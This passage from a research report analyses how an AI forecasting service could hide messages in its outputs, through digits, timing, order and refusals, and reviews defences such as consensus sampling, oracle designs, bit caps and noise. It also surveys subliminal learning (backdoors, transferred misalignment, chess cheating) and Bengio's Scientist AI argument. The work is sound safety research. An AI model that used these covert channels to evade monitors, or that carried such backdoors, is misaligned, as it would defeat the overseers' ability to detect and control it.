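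The bound on mutual information also assumes a fixed question. When questions vary, as with a million different parcels, Kalai and colleagues use maximal leakage, the strict measure introduced earlier. They prove that an answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits more about the message than the safe models' answers would.

### Enough safe models, and enough agreement

Neither bound holds if fewer than s of the models are safe. Running three copies of one model gives no protection, because all three would make the same shifts. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different groups to fail more independently, but such models also disagree more often, and the program abstains when they do.

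Overlap measures how much the safe models agree. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each answer. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance that the program abstains after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing that it abstains less than 1% of the time takes 44 rounds, but that many rounds raise the limit on hidden information to 5.5 bits per forecast, close to the 6.66 bits that a forecast in whole percents can hold at most.

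Models' outputs overlap more on short answers, such as forecasts, than on long texts. But if each model calculates one exact probability instead of sampling, a model that gives 63% has no overlap with one that gives 64%. Rounding both to the nearest 10 percentage points would make them agree, but it would reduce accuracy by the amount calculated earlier.

### A short menu of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use "oracle" to mean an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume it is extremely capable and wants to escape. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a fixed list of answers that people believe are safe. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with yes or no.

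Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

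The running example has the same problem on a larger scale. At a million forecasts a day, a service that answers only "likely" or "unlikely" could give out 1,000 bits in about 86 seconds. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to ask only questions that people can split into parts and check one at a time, finishing with each answer before asking for the next. If each parcel takes a day to arrive, 1,000 one-bit answers would take 1,000 days, and the service would issue only one forecast a day.

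Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. In a small, random share of cases, a program hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. If I is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is the score, the reward is

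I × S.

An oracle that optimizes only for this reward does best by honestly predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the running example, the service could hide and score 1% of its daily forecasts (10,000) and publish the other 990,000.

Such forecasts can look wrong when people act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small program to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose profits depended partly on the published prediction. A company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The program's error fell to zero on unpublished predictions but not on published ones. A monitor comparing forecasts with outcomes would therefore have to use the unpublished predictions, or might mistake this effect for a hidden shift.

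The counterfactual design removes a reason to send a message but doesn't limit the number of bits, and it works only if the reward is the oracle's only goal. In a 2019 forum post, *Contest*, Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to put to both kinds of oracle. One commenter replied that the counterfactual kind would be extremely dangerous if it had any ulterior motive. Another asked about a case in which a different AI, in order to manipulate people, had shaped the events that an oracle was predicting. Even an honest oracle would then pass on that AI's message.

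### A lifetime cap

A defender can also cap the total number of bits the system may ever give out, and stop the system when it reaches the cap. The table shows how long a cap of 1,000 bits would last if the defender counted every forecast as carrying as many bits as it could.

| Defence | Most bits per forecast | Forecasts before the cap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percents | 6.66 | 150 | 13 seconds |
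| Consensus sampling with three rounds | 2 | 500 | 43 seconds |
| "Likely" or "unlikely" | 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Recomputation with 2% of forecasts open | 0.02 | 50,000 | 72 minutes |
| Noise at epsilon 0.1 | 0.0072 | 139,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The recomputation figure covers only alterations made after the model has run. With exact recomputation, those alterations would use none of the cap. The noise figure assumes shifts of at most 1 point. For a sender in the weights, a cap without noise is practical only if the system answers just a few important questions in total.

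Companies already limit output to protect model weights. Anthropic, for example, restricts how fast data can leave its systems so that nobody can copy the weights out unnoticed. This works because the weights are very large, but it would not stop a short message. A 1-terabyte model is 8 billion times larger than a 1,000-bit instruction. At a rate that would take 200 days to leak the model, the instruction would get out in about 2 milliseconds.

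The defender also needs a rule for when the system reaches the cap. Starting a new budget would remove the lifetime limit, as it did with the daily budgets for noise. Replacing the model may not help either, because a successor with the same code could continue the message where the old model stopped. The safest rule is to switch to a simple forecast that involves no AI, such as the share of parcels that arrived late last year.

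Customers could also use up the cap on purpose. *Big Bird* (2025) deals with this in a system that measures online advertising, where many websites draw on one shared privacy budget. It gives each site a quota and limits how many new sites can get one from a single user action. These quotas stop an attacker from exhausting the budget for everyone else, but they don't improve privacy. A forecasting service with 100 customers could likewise allow each one 10 of the 1,000 bits.

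The stopping point should not depend on the model's forecasts. If the service deducted more from the budget for unusual forecasts, the model could influence when the budget ran out. Choosing among a million possible stopping points would convey another 20 bits.

### Timing, order and refusals

A defender who controls every digit of the forecasts can still miss a message hidden in how the service delivers them. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot use timing or other side channels. Qin and colleagues' definition of repeatable results doesn't require the system to answer requests at a particular time, in a particular order, or at all.

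If a sender can delay a reply long enough for the receiver to notice, each forecast can carry an extra bit, and 1,000 forecasts are enough to send the instruction. The defender can prevent this by collecting the forecasts and releasing them together at fixed times.

The order of the forecasts can carry even more. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to arrange 168 forecasts, so their order alone could convey the instruction. The order of a million forecasts could hold 18.5 million bits, nearly three times as many as the whole percents could. Sorting the forecasts by parcel number before release removes this channel without any loss to customers.

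Refusals are harder to deal with, because a service may have good reasons not to answer. Leaving out 66 forecasts in a million could convey the instruction, just as altering 66 could, but the receiver could spot the gaps without knowing the honest predictions. If the defender tolerates refusals on 1% of forecasts, the pattern of gaps could carry up to about 81,000 bits a day.

The limit for consensus sampling already includes abstentions, but an unsafe model can influence how often they happen. In the earlier one-round example, the program abstains 25% of the time if the third model always outputs 63%, and 50% of the time if it always outputs 70%.

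A defender can rerun the model to check that a refusal was not added later, but this again misses a sender in the model's weights. Replacing every refusal with a forecast of 50% hides most of the pattern, because the receiver can't tell these replacements from honest forecasts of 50%. If honest predictions are calibrated and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, replacing 1% of them this way adds about 0.0008 to the average Brier score.

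## What language models have passed on through numbers

AI companies often train one language model on the outputs of another, which is a cheap way to copy its abilities. The new model can also pick up unrelated traits this way, which is the subliminal learning introduced earlier. In several experiments, the outputs were only lists of numbers. These experiments are the closest there is to direct evidence of what an AI system's numbers can carry unnoticed, although the receiver is a model in training rather than a person who knows a code.

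### A preference for owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls. This copy, the teacher, then continued lists of random numbers with answers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers kept only answers that fit a strict format of numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned (trained a little further) a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these answers and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

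The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on lists of numbers does not by itself explain the change. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems. Several follow-up studies trained the student on 10,000 answers, which contain at most 100,000 numbers, or a tenth of what the service in the running example issues in a day.

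In a more worrying version, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still began to give harmful answers. The same thing happened when the teacher solved maths problems and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not change in this way.

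Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data. They asked language models to classify the lists, gave a model many lists as examples in its prompt, and read many of the lists themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The transfer usually failed between different models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each pairing had at least five runs, each with a different animal. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in April 2026, Cloud and colleagues therefore limit the effect to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

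### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this limit. If the teacher and student start with identical weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever it is about, moves the student towards the teacher.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a model that outputs a single number. Suppose that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J list how strongly each weight affects the answer to some unrelated question. The teacher's answer to that question then differs from the student's by about J·d, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its effect. Training the student to match the teacher's answer changes its weights by

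s = η(J·d)J,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether the step goes towards the teacher, we multiply it by d in the same way:

s·d = η(J·d)².

A square is never negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher.

Suppose the model has two weights, the trait changed them by 0.3 and 0.1, and their effects on the answer to an unrelated question are 1 and 2. The teacher's answer is then higher by 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.05 and 0.1, leaving differences of 0.25 and 0. Training on the unrelated question has therefore reduced the distance between the two models from 0.32 to 0.25.

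If the two models start with different weights, the same weight can serve a different function in each. Their answers then differ for many reasons besides the trait, so training the student to match the teacher's answers is not guaranteed to bring it closer to the trait. Even with identical weights, the step may not move the student in the teacher's direction, because J·d can be zero. Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem shows whether transfer can happen but not how much will occur.

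Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the effect through to the student's behaviour. They use a kernel, which measures how much a change of weights that alters one output also alters another. The kernel determines both how far learning the trait shifts the teacher's unrelated outputs and how far matching those outputs shifts the student's trait. When the teacher and student start with the same weights, the same kernel applies in both directions. The combined effect is then like a squared number, so again it cannot be negative.

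This is exact only for a single step. In longer training, the weights drift and other examples interfere, but Li and colleagues argue that these disturbances mostly average out. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they measured a pull towards the teacher's skill that was weak and noisy at each step but consistently positive.

They gave that network some extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student then recognised 75% of the digits without having trained on any. A student with different starting weights recognised 10%, no better than guessing. Cloud and colleagues had reported a similar result.

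Li and colleagues also repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats, and collected 2,000 answers from each model. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time, the unbiased teacher's student 2.9%, and the biased teacher's student 91.1%. In a related test, the teacher's answers to medical questions passed on less of the preference than its random numbers did (34% versus 91%).

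A forecast is more like an answer to a medical question than like a random number, because facts about the parcel or pump largely determine it. This suggests that forecasts would pass on traits less readily than random numbers do, but neither study tested forecasts.

### Frequencies, order and different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) asked which property of the numbers carries a preference. They recorded how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's answers. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order and any connection to the prompt.

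These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, a small research model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo-1B, a larger one. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. So the signal depends largely on the frequencies in some models, and mostly on the order of the numbers in others.

A monitor that has a model known to be free of the trait could compare the two models' numbers to detect a change in how often certain numbers appear. A change in their order is harder to detect, and a forecasting service cannot remove it by shuffling its forecasts, because each forecast belongs to a particular parcel or pump.

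Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights. They trained thousands of students and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows some of their results for Pythia models.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
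| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer but not that they are necessary. But it weakens the earlier conclusion that different models are safe from each other. Most of the increases are small enough that an experiment with a few runs could easily miss them, though the largest between Pythia models with different starting weights and training order was 61 points. The strongest of these Pythia transfers often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may overstate what would happen in practice.

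When the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The ability to pass on a preference was also separate from the ability to acquire one. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. A company that tests a model only on its own outputs could therefore miss how those outputs would affect another model.

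### Skills and conditional behaviour

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more complicated than a favourite animal, with teachers and students based on the same model. One was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise.

| What the teacher learned | What the student saw | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
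|---|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters | Answers to unrelated questions | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% (original model) |
| To answer in French after a woman's name | Numbers | 95.5% of prompts | 23.5% of prompts | 0.0% (a man's name or none) |
| To cheat at computer chess | Numbers | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% (original model) |
| To predict the outputs of a random network | Mostly lists of words | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 (simple linear formula) |

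The last row gives the share of the variation that each one explained. The French rule also worked in 20.2% of cases for women's names outside the teacher's training data. On the names the teacher had trained on, individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. In the chess experiment, each of the three students played only 64 games, but students of ordinary teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of theirs.

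The random network is the best test of whether unrelated outputs can carry arbitrary information. It computes four numbers from four others by a rule that Dubiński and colleagues generated at random, so the student could not have learned it before. The student learned part of the rule only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned to output four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

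Transfer to a different model failed again in the letter-counting test. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the outputs

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to a model's weights made subliminal learning stronger. They tested Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the same noisy copy of each model as the starting point for both teacher and student. Over ten repetitions, the student's preference changed 1.9 times as much as without noise in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama.

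Hadley and Gultepe wanted to know whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A model that prefers cats might list more nines, for example, because cats are said to have nine lives. Noise should weaken a learned association like that. Since it strengthened the transfer instead, they conclude that accidental features of the weights play a crucial role. The teacher and student share these features, as a sender and receiver share a secret key.

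A defender's noise works differently because it is added to the outputs, and the student has no copy of it. No published experiment seems to have tested how this affects subliminal learning.

The closest evidence on noise comes from the French backdoor. A number that the teacher draws at random carries less information than the probabilities behind it, so drawing acts as a kind of noise. With the probabilities, 90,000 lists were enough for the result in the table. Dubiński and colleagues used 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, when the student had only the drawn numbers. That student answered in French on up to 17.0% of the prompts with women's names, though this fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the factor of 50 doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

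In theory, adding noise to the outputs should slow the transfer more than prevent it. In the two-weight example, noise in the teacher's answer would change each training step but not the average step, so it would largely cancel out over many forecasts, as it does for a coded message.

Differential privacy would give a firm limit that still holds when a model trains on the published numbers, because training is just another way of processing them. But the limit would have to be very low. Picking one of the 55 animals Hadley and Gultepe worked with takes 5.8 bits, so a defence that held a day's forecasts to 1,000 bits would still allow more than 170 such choices.

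### Rewriting the data

One possible defence is to keep the meaning of the training data and change the wording. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a preference can survive when the meaning is fixed. They gave a GPT-4.1 nano teacher 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and asked it to paraphrase them faithfully. A second model scored every paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that strayed from the original meaning. They then trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

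Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral one. For eagles, the increase was 11.1 points. The increases for elephants and wolves were each less than 3 points, and the 3.6-point increase for owls could have been due to chance. By comparison, Gisler and colleagues put the increase for owls in the original number experiment at 48 points.

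The transfer was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. After a teacher model that favored dolphins paraphrased insults such as a statement calling dolphins vicious bullies, its students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often.

In these tests, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases itself. The results show that checking the meaning of the data is not enough, but they don't show what would happen if a trusted model rewrote a biased teacher's text. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. Forecasts have no wording to change. The closest equivalent is rounding, which still leaves a shift in the remaining digits.

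### Agreement among several teachers

Consensus sampling, described earlier, accepts a whole answer if enough models are likely to give it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, apply a similar idea to every token to generate new training data. They fine-tune a separate teacher on each of several datasets, use the teachers' combined probabilities to generate new answers, and train a fresh student on those answers.

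Their main rule against subliminal traits keeps only the changes that all the teachers share. Suppose the original model gives an event a 60% chance, one teacher gives it 64% and another 61%. The combined forecast is 61%, because the rule keeps only the smaller increase. If one teacher raises the probability and the other lowers it, the forecast stays at 60%.

In a test with Qwen3-8B, two datasets both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained numbers from a model that favored pandas, and the other contained numbers from a model that favored eagles. The final student model still ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the original model's. The researchers also tried consensus sampling on whole answers, which left more of the animal preference.

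The method fails if too many teachers share the same flaw. Narang and colleagues tested it with four teachers, three of which had learned to give bad medical advice. Requiring all four to agree kept bad advice to between 2.5% and 5% of answers, but when only three had to agree, 36 of 80 answers (45%) were bad. An attacker could create such agreement on purpose by supplying several datasets under different names.

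### Detecting affected data and models

Detection works better after training than before it. Madl tried to predict whether a trait would transfer by comparing the direction of the student's first training step with how the teacher changed when it learned the trait. In a small digit-recognising network, this almost perfectly separated 25 cases where the trait transferred from 29 where it did not. None of the screens he tried worked reliably in full language models.

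Simple traits can still be found after training. When a student had acquired a preference for a single word, a scan for words that had become unusually likely identified that word in nearly every case, without it being specified in advance.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, was much harder to detect. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency even though Madl hid the words for agreeing and correcting from it during training. The transferred sycophancy evaded all four audits he tried, in two families of models. But the training prompts contained factual claims for the model to agree or disagree with, so the data was not wholly unrelated to sycophancy.

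*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can find a trait without knowing what it is, provided that the same teacher has produced several kinds of data. The method fine-tunes the original model separately on each kind and compares how the weights change. The changes from learning useful skills should differ between datasets, while those from the trait should be much the same. The method therefore favours consistent changes over large but inconsistent ones. In the simplest case, it divides the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets. A direction with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, while one with an average of 5 and a variance of 5 scores 1.

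They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of data, including numbers, code and summaries of news stories. They estimated the trait from nine and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. In the tasks where they measured performance, some correction strength removed the animal preference without making the student worse at the task. A much stronger change in the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which can reveal the trait to an investigator.

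The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also relies on the trait appearing consistently. Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors, which stay hidden until their trigger appears.

Hadley and Gultepe tried to detect a trait in the data without training a student. They calculated the weight changes that the data would cause in the original model. These changes revealed the preference when the researchers had created it by directly adjusting the teacher's internal signals. They do not report the same success when they had created it with an instruction in the prompt.

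### Faces hidden in a classifier

In at least one experiment, a model's predictions carried specific data that someone had deliberately put there. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, imagined a company that trains a model on private data using software from a dishonest supplier. The supplier never sees the data or the training, but can later use the finished model.

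If the supplier gets the model itself, the secret can be stored in the last digits of the model's weights, which hardly matter, like the meaningless digits in the weather data. One text classifier held 57 million hidden bits this way, enough for 70% of its 10,000 training documents, with no loss of accuracy.

The supplier can also extract data even if it sees only the predictions. Song and colleagues' software trained a model both to tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's and to give fixed answers to a set of meaningless images. Those answers encoded faces from the private data. With one bit per answer, the researchers recovered 17 recognisable faces from 170,000 queries. The model still classified 96.9% of ordinary faces correctly, only half a percentage point less than normal.

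At that rate, 1,000 queries would be enough for the instruction in the running example. But the receiver has to send those particular queries, and the answers to ordinary ones contain nothing hidden. A forecasting service could block this by accepting only questions about real parcels and pumps from its own records. Recomputing the forecasts would not help, because the secret is in the model's weights.

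### How a trait differs from an instruction

A trait is a tendency that shows up in much of what a model does, such as naming owls or agreeing with users, while an instruction has particular content, such as which pump to switch off and on what day. The student in an owl experiment already has the concept of an owl, so the numbers only have to strengthen a preference it could have had anyway. To pass on a date or a serial number, they would have to convey which one.

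Partial success also means something different for a trait than for an instruction. A student that answers in French on 23.5% of the relevant prompts has clearly acquired something from its teacher. An instruction with most of its letters wrong is useless unless the sender has protected it with an error-correcting code, and the subliminal learning experiments used no such code. A trait also affects only a model that trains on the numbers, while anyone who knows the encoding can read an instruction.

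No published experiment appears to have shown ordinary forecasts carrying a specific instruction. In subliminal learning, the closest example is the French backdoor, a conditional rule that passed through numbers, but the student learned it as an imperfect habit. Song and colleagues recovered specific data from predictions, but only by asking questions they had prepared in advance.

The number experiments also gave the teacher much more freedom than a forecaster has. When a model continues a random list, 285 is as good an answer as 574, and no later event will prove it wrong. A forecaster is supposed to give its actual estimate, which can be scored against the outcome. Apparently, nobody has yet tested whether even a simple preference for owls can be passed on through forecasts scored for accuracy.

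## Whether an AI predictor would coordinate its errors

Shannon's formula gives the amount of hidden information a set of forecasts can carry (its capacity), but not how likely a system is to use that capacity (its propensity). With 5 points of noise, the service in the running example could leak 28,000 bits a day, but it would leak nothing if its model had no tendency to encode messages.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that a predictor trained the right way would almost certainly have no tendency to coordinate its errors. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a design called Scientist AI on this principle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version of the argument.

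### A predictor without preferences

The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. This idealised honest prediction can be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen.

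The training data separate facts from claims. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the Predictor learns only that the claim was made there, and has to infer why. Bengio and colleagues expect this to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

Training also never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause, a property called consequence-invariance. The Predictor can learn to forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, but its developers must not reward it based on the actual effects, or choose between two versions by how accurate each was after release.

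Before releasing an answer, a separate program has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is published and if it is withheld. If publishing raises that probability by more than a set threshold, the program withholds the answer. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

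### Why harmful patterns should be rare

Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many wrong answers or very large errors. To help cause such a harm, the Predictor would have to keep underestimating the danger in a coordinated way. They argue that few of the possible predictors do this, and that nothing in training favours those few.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained the rarity with the board game Go. Suppose only one move in 100 is good enough against a strong opponent, and a player has to find about 100 such moves. A player who moves at random succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

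Likewise, in the running example, if the service moves every forecast up or down by 1 point, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0001 whatever the pattern, so training on that score penalizes a meaningless pattern and an instruction equally. But if all patterns are equally likely, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, encodes a particular 1,000-bit instruction in a particular code. Even with a billion harmful instructions and a billion possible codes, the chance of producing one is below 10⁻²⁸².

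### The theorem

The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous predictor at training step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the release check in place raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harm, so an A_safe of 0.1 allows the odds of harm to rise by about 10.5%. Bengio and colleagues measure this risk using the Bayesian posterior, so the guarantee does not cover hazards that are not evident from the data.

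Bengio and colleagues take the predictors that exist before training, when the network's weights are random, and sort them into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

If at most one predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most the product of those two bounds, C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher.

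It is hard to show that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would rarely produce one in the low-loss bands that matter most. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect it to be small, because training receives no direct signal about which predictors are dangerous. But this isn't proof, since dangerous predictors might share some feature that training favours for other reasons.

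### Ten thousand wrong answers

To give a sense of scale, the paper describes a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks before users see them. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well at the start. Suppose this takes 100 wrongly approved replies for each user, or 10,000 in total, and that 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is

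0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. R_shell is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whether or not the errors are correlated. But the tiny number depends entirely on independence, because the same 1% gives very different results if errors occur together.

| Which errors occur together | Share of predictors that make all 10,000 |
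|---|---|
| None | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| All 100 with the same user | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| All 10,000 | 10⁻² |

The same network weights produce all 10,000 judgments, so the errors are likely to be related. A predictor that mistakes emotional dependence for friendship, for example, would probably do so with every user.

The paper's appendix replaces independent errors with a geometric argument. Treat a predictor's errors on d questions as an arrow in d dimensions that is equally likely to point in any direction. If m of the dimensions matter for the harm, they contain on average a share r = m/d of the squared error. The chance that they contain a larger share v is at most e^(−dD/2), where

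D = v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r)).

With a million questions of which 1,000 matter, r is 0.1%. If danger requires a share of 1%, its probability is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues warn that this result can fail if the errors that matter hardly affect the training loss. Suppose predictors in a band differ mostly along 2,000 dimensions, including the 1,000 that matter. The average share is then 50%, and nearly every predictor exceeds 1%.

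### One feature can shift many answers

Experiments on language models show that errors across unrelated questions can have a common cause. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to give harmful answers in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The model then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

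The researchers looked for the cause among 2.1 million features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. They called the most important one a toxic persona, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

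The effect also appeared when the only training signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than a set of example answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. If so, training can produce thousands of errors by strengthening one thing the model has already learned, without having to find each error separately.

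Later work partly supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied four models and found that a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the change after training. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect can appear even when training is restricted to a rank-1 adapter, about the simplest change to a layer's weights, but researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but most of that improvement came from a difference in answer length. It also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment.

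Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closest to testing whether misbehaviour is rare among models with similar losses. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task, looking for models that learned it equally well but behaved better outside it. They found no strong examples, so in that experiment, at least, misbehaviour was not rare.

The experiments undermine the step of multiplying 1% by itself 10,000 times. The transfer of traits through numbers, described in the previous section, is further evidence that a small change in a model can shift many unrelated outputs. But the experiments don't show that the Predictor would be dangerous. In the main experiments, the researchers rewarded bad answers or supplied them as examples, while the Predictor's training would penalise them. The models had also learned to imitate human writing, which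 separating facts from claims is supposed to prevent.

A common cause explains the chatbot's errors better than it explains a hidden message. The chatbot's errors all go in the same direction, so one feature that lowers every risk estimate is enough to produce them. A message needs some forecasts shifted up and others down, so raising every forecast by 1 point would convey hardly any information. A single internal rule could produce a mix of shifts if the rule contained both an instruction and a code. Such a rule is much more than a general tendency, and no experiment described here found one arising by accident.

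Training on questions about harm should make a shared error more visible. Bengio and colleagues require these questions to have a minimum weight in the training loss. But if that weight is 1% and the loss works like the Brier score, lowering every risk estimate by 1 percentage point adds only 0.000001 to the loss. A logarithmic score would penalise the same error more heavily when the harm is rare.

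### Acceptable answers can add up

The release check evaluates one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect, even if the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior exactly. Their argument must therefore also assume that the total risk from all the answers released under an ideal predictor stays below A_safe, which passing every individual check does not establish.

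Suppose the check allows any forecast that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.001, and the effects add up. A harm with a starting probability of one in a million has log-odds of −13.8, so about 14,000 forecasts could raise its probability to 50%. The service in the running example issues that many in 20 minutes. To keep the total increase in log-odds over a day below 0.1, the limit for each forecast would have to be 0.0000001, and no realistic accuracy test could confirm a difference that small.

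The paper suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, or keeping a running total, but leaves the details to future work. Remembering earlier answers would help if the last piece of a dangerous plan stood out, but it would help less against a message with an error-correcting code, because no single forecast completes the message.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, gives the example of a trusted AI that predicts the stock market. People buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, so prices move in the direction it predicted.

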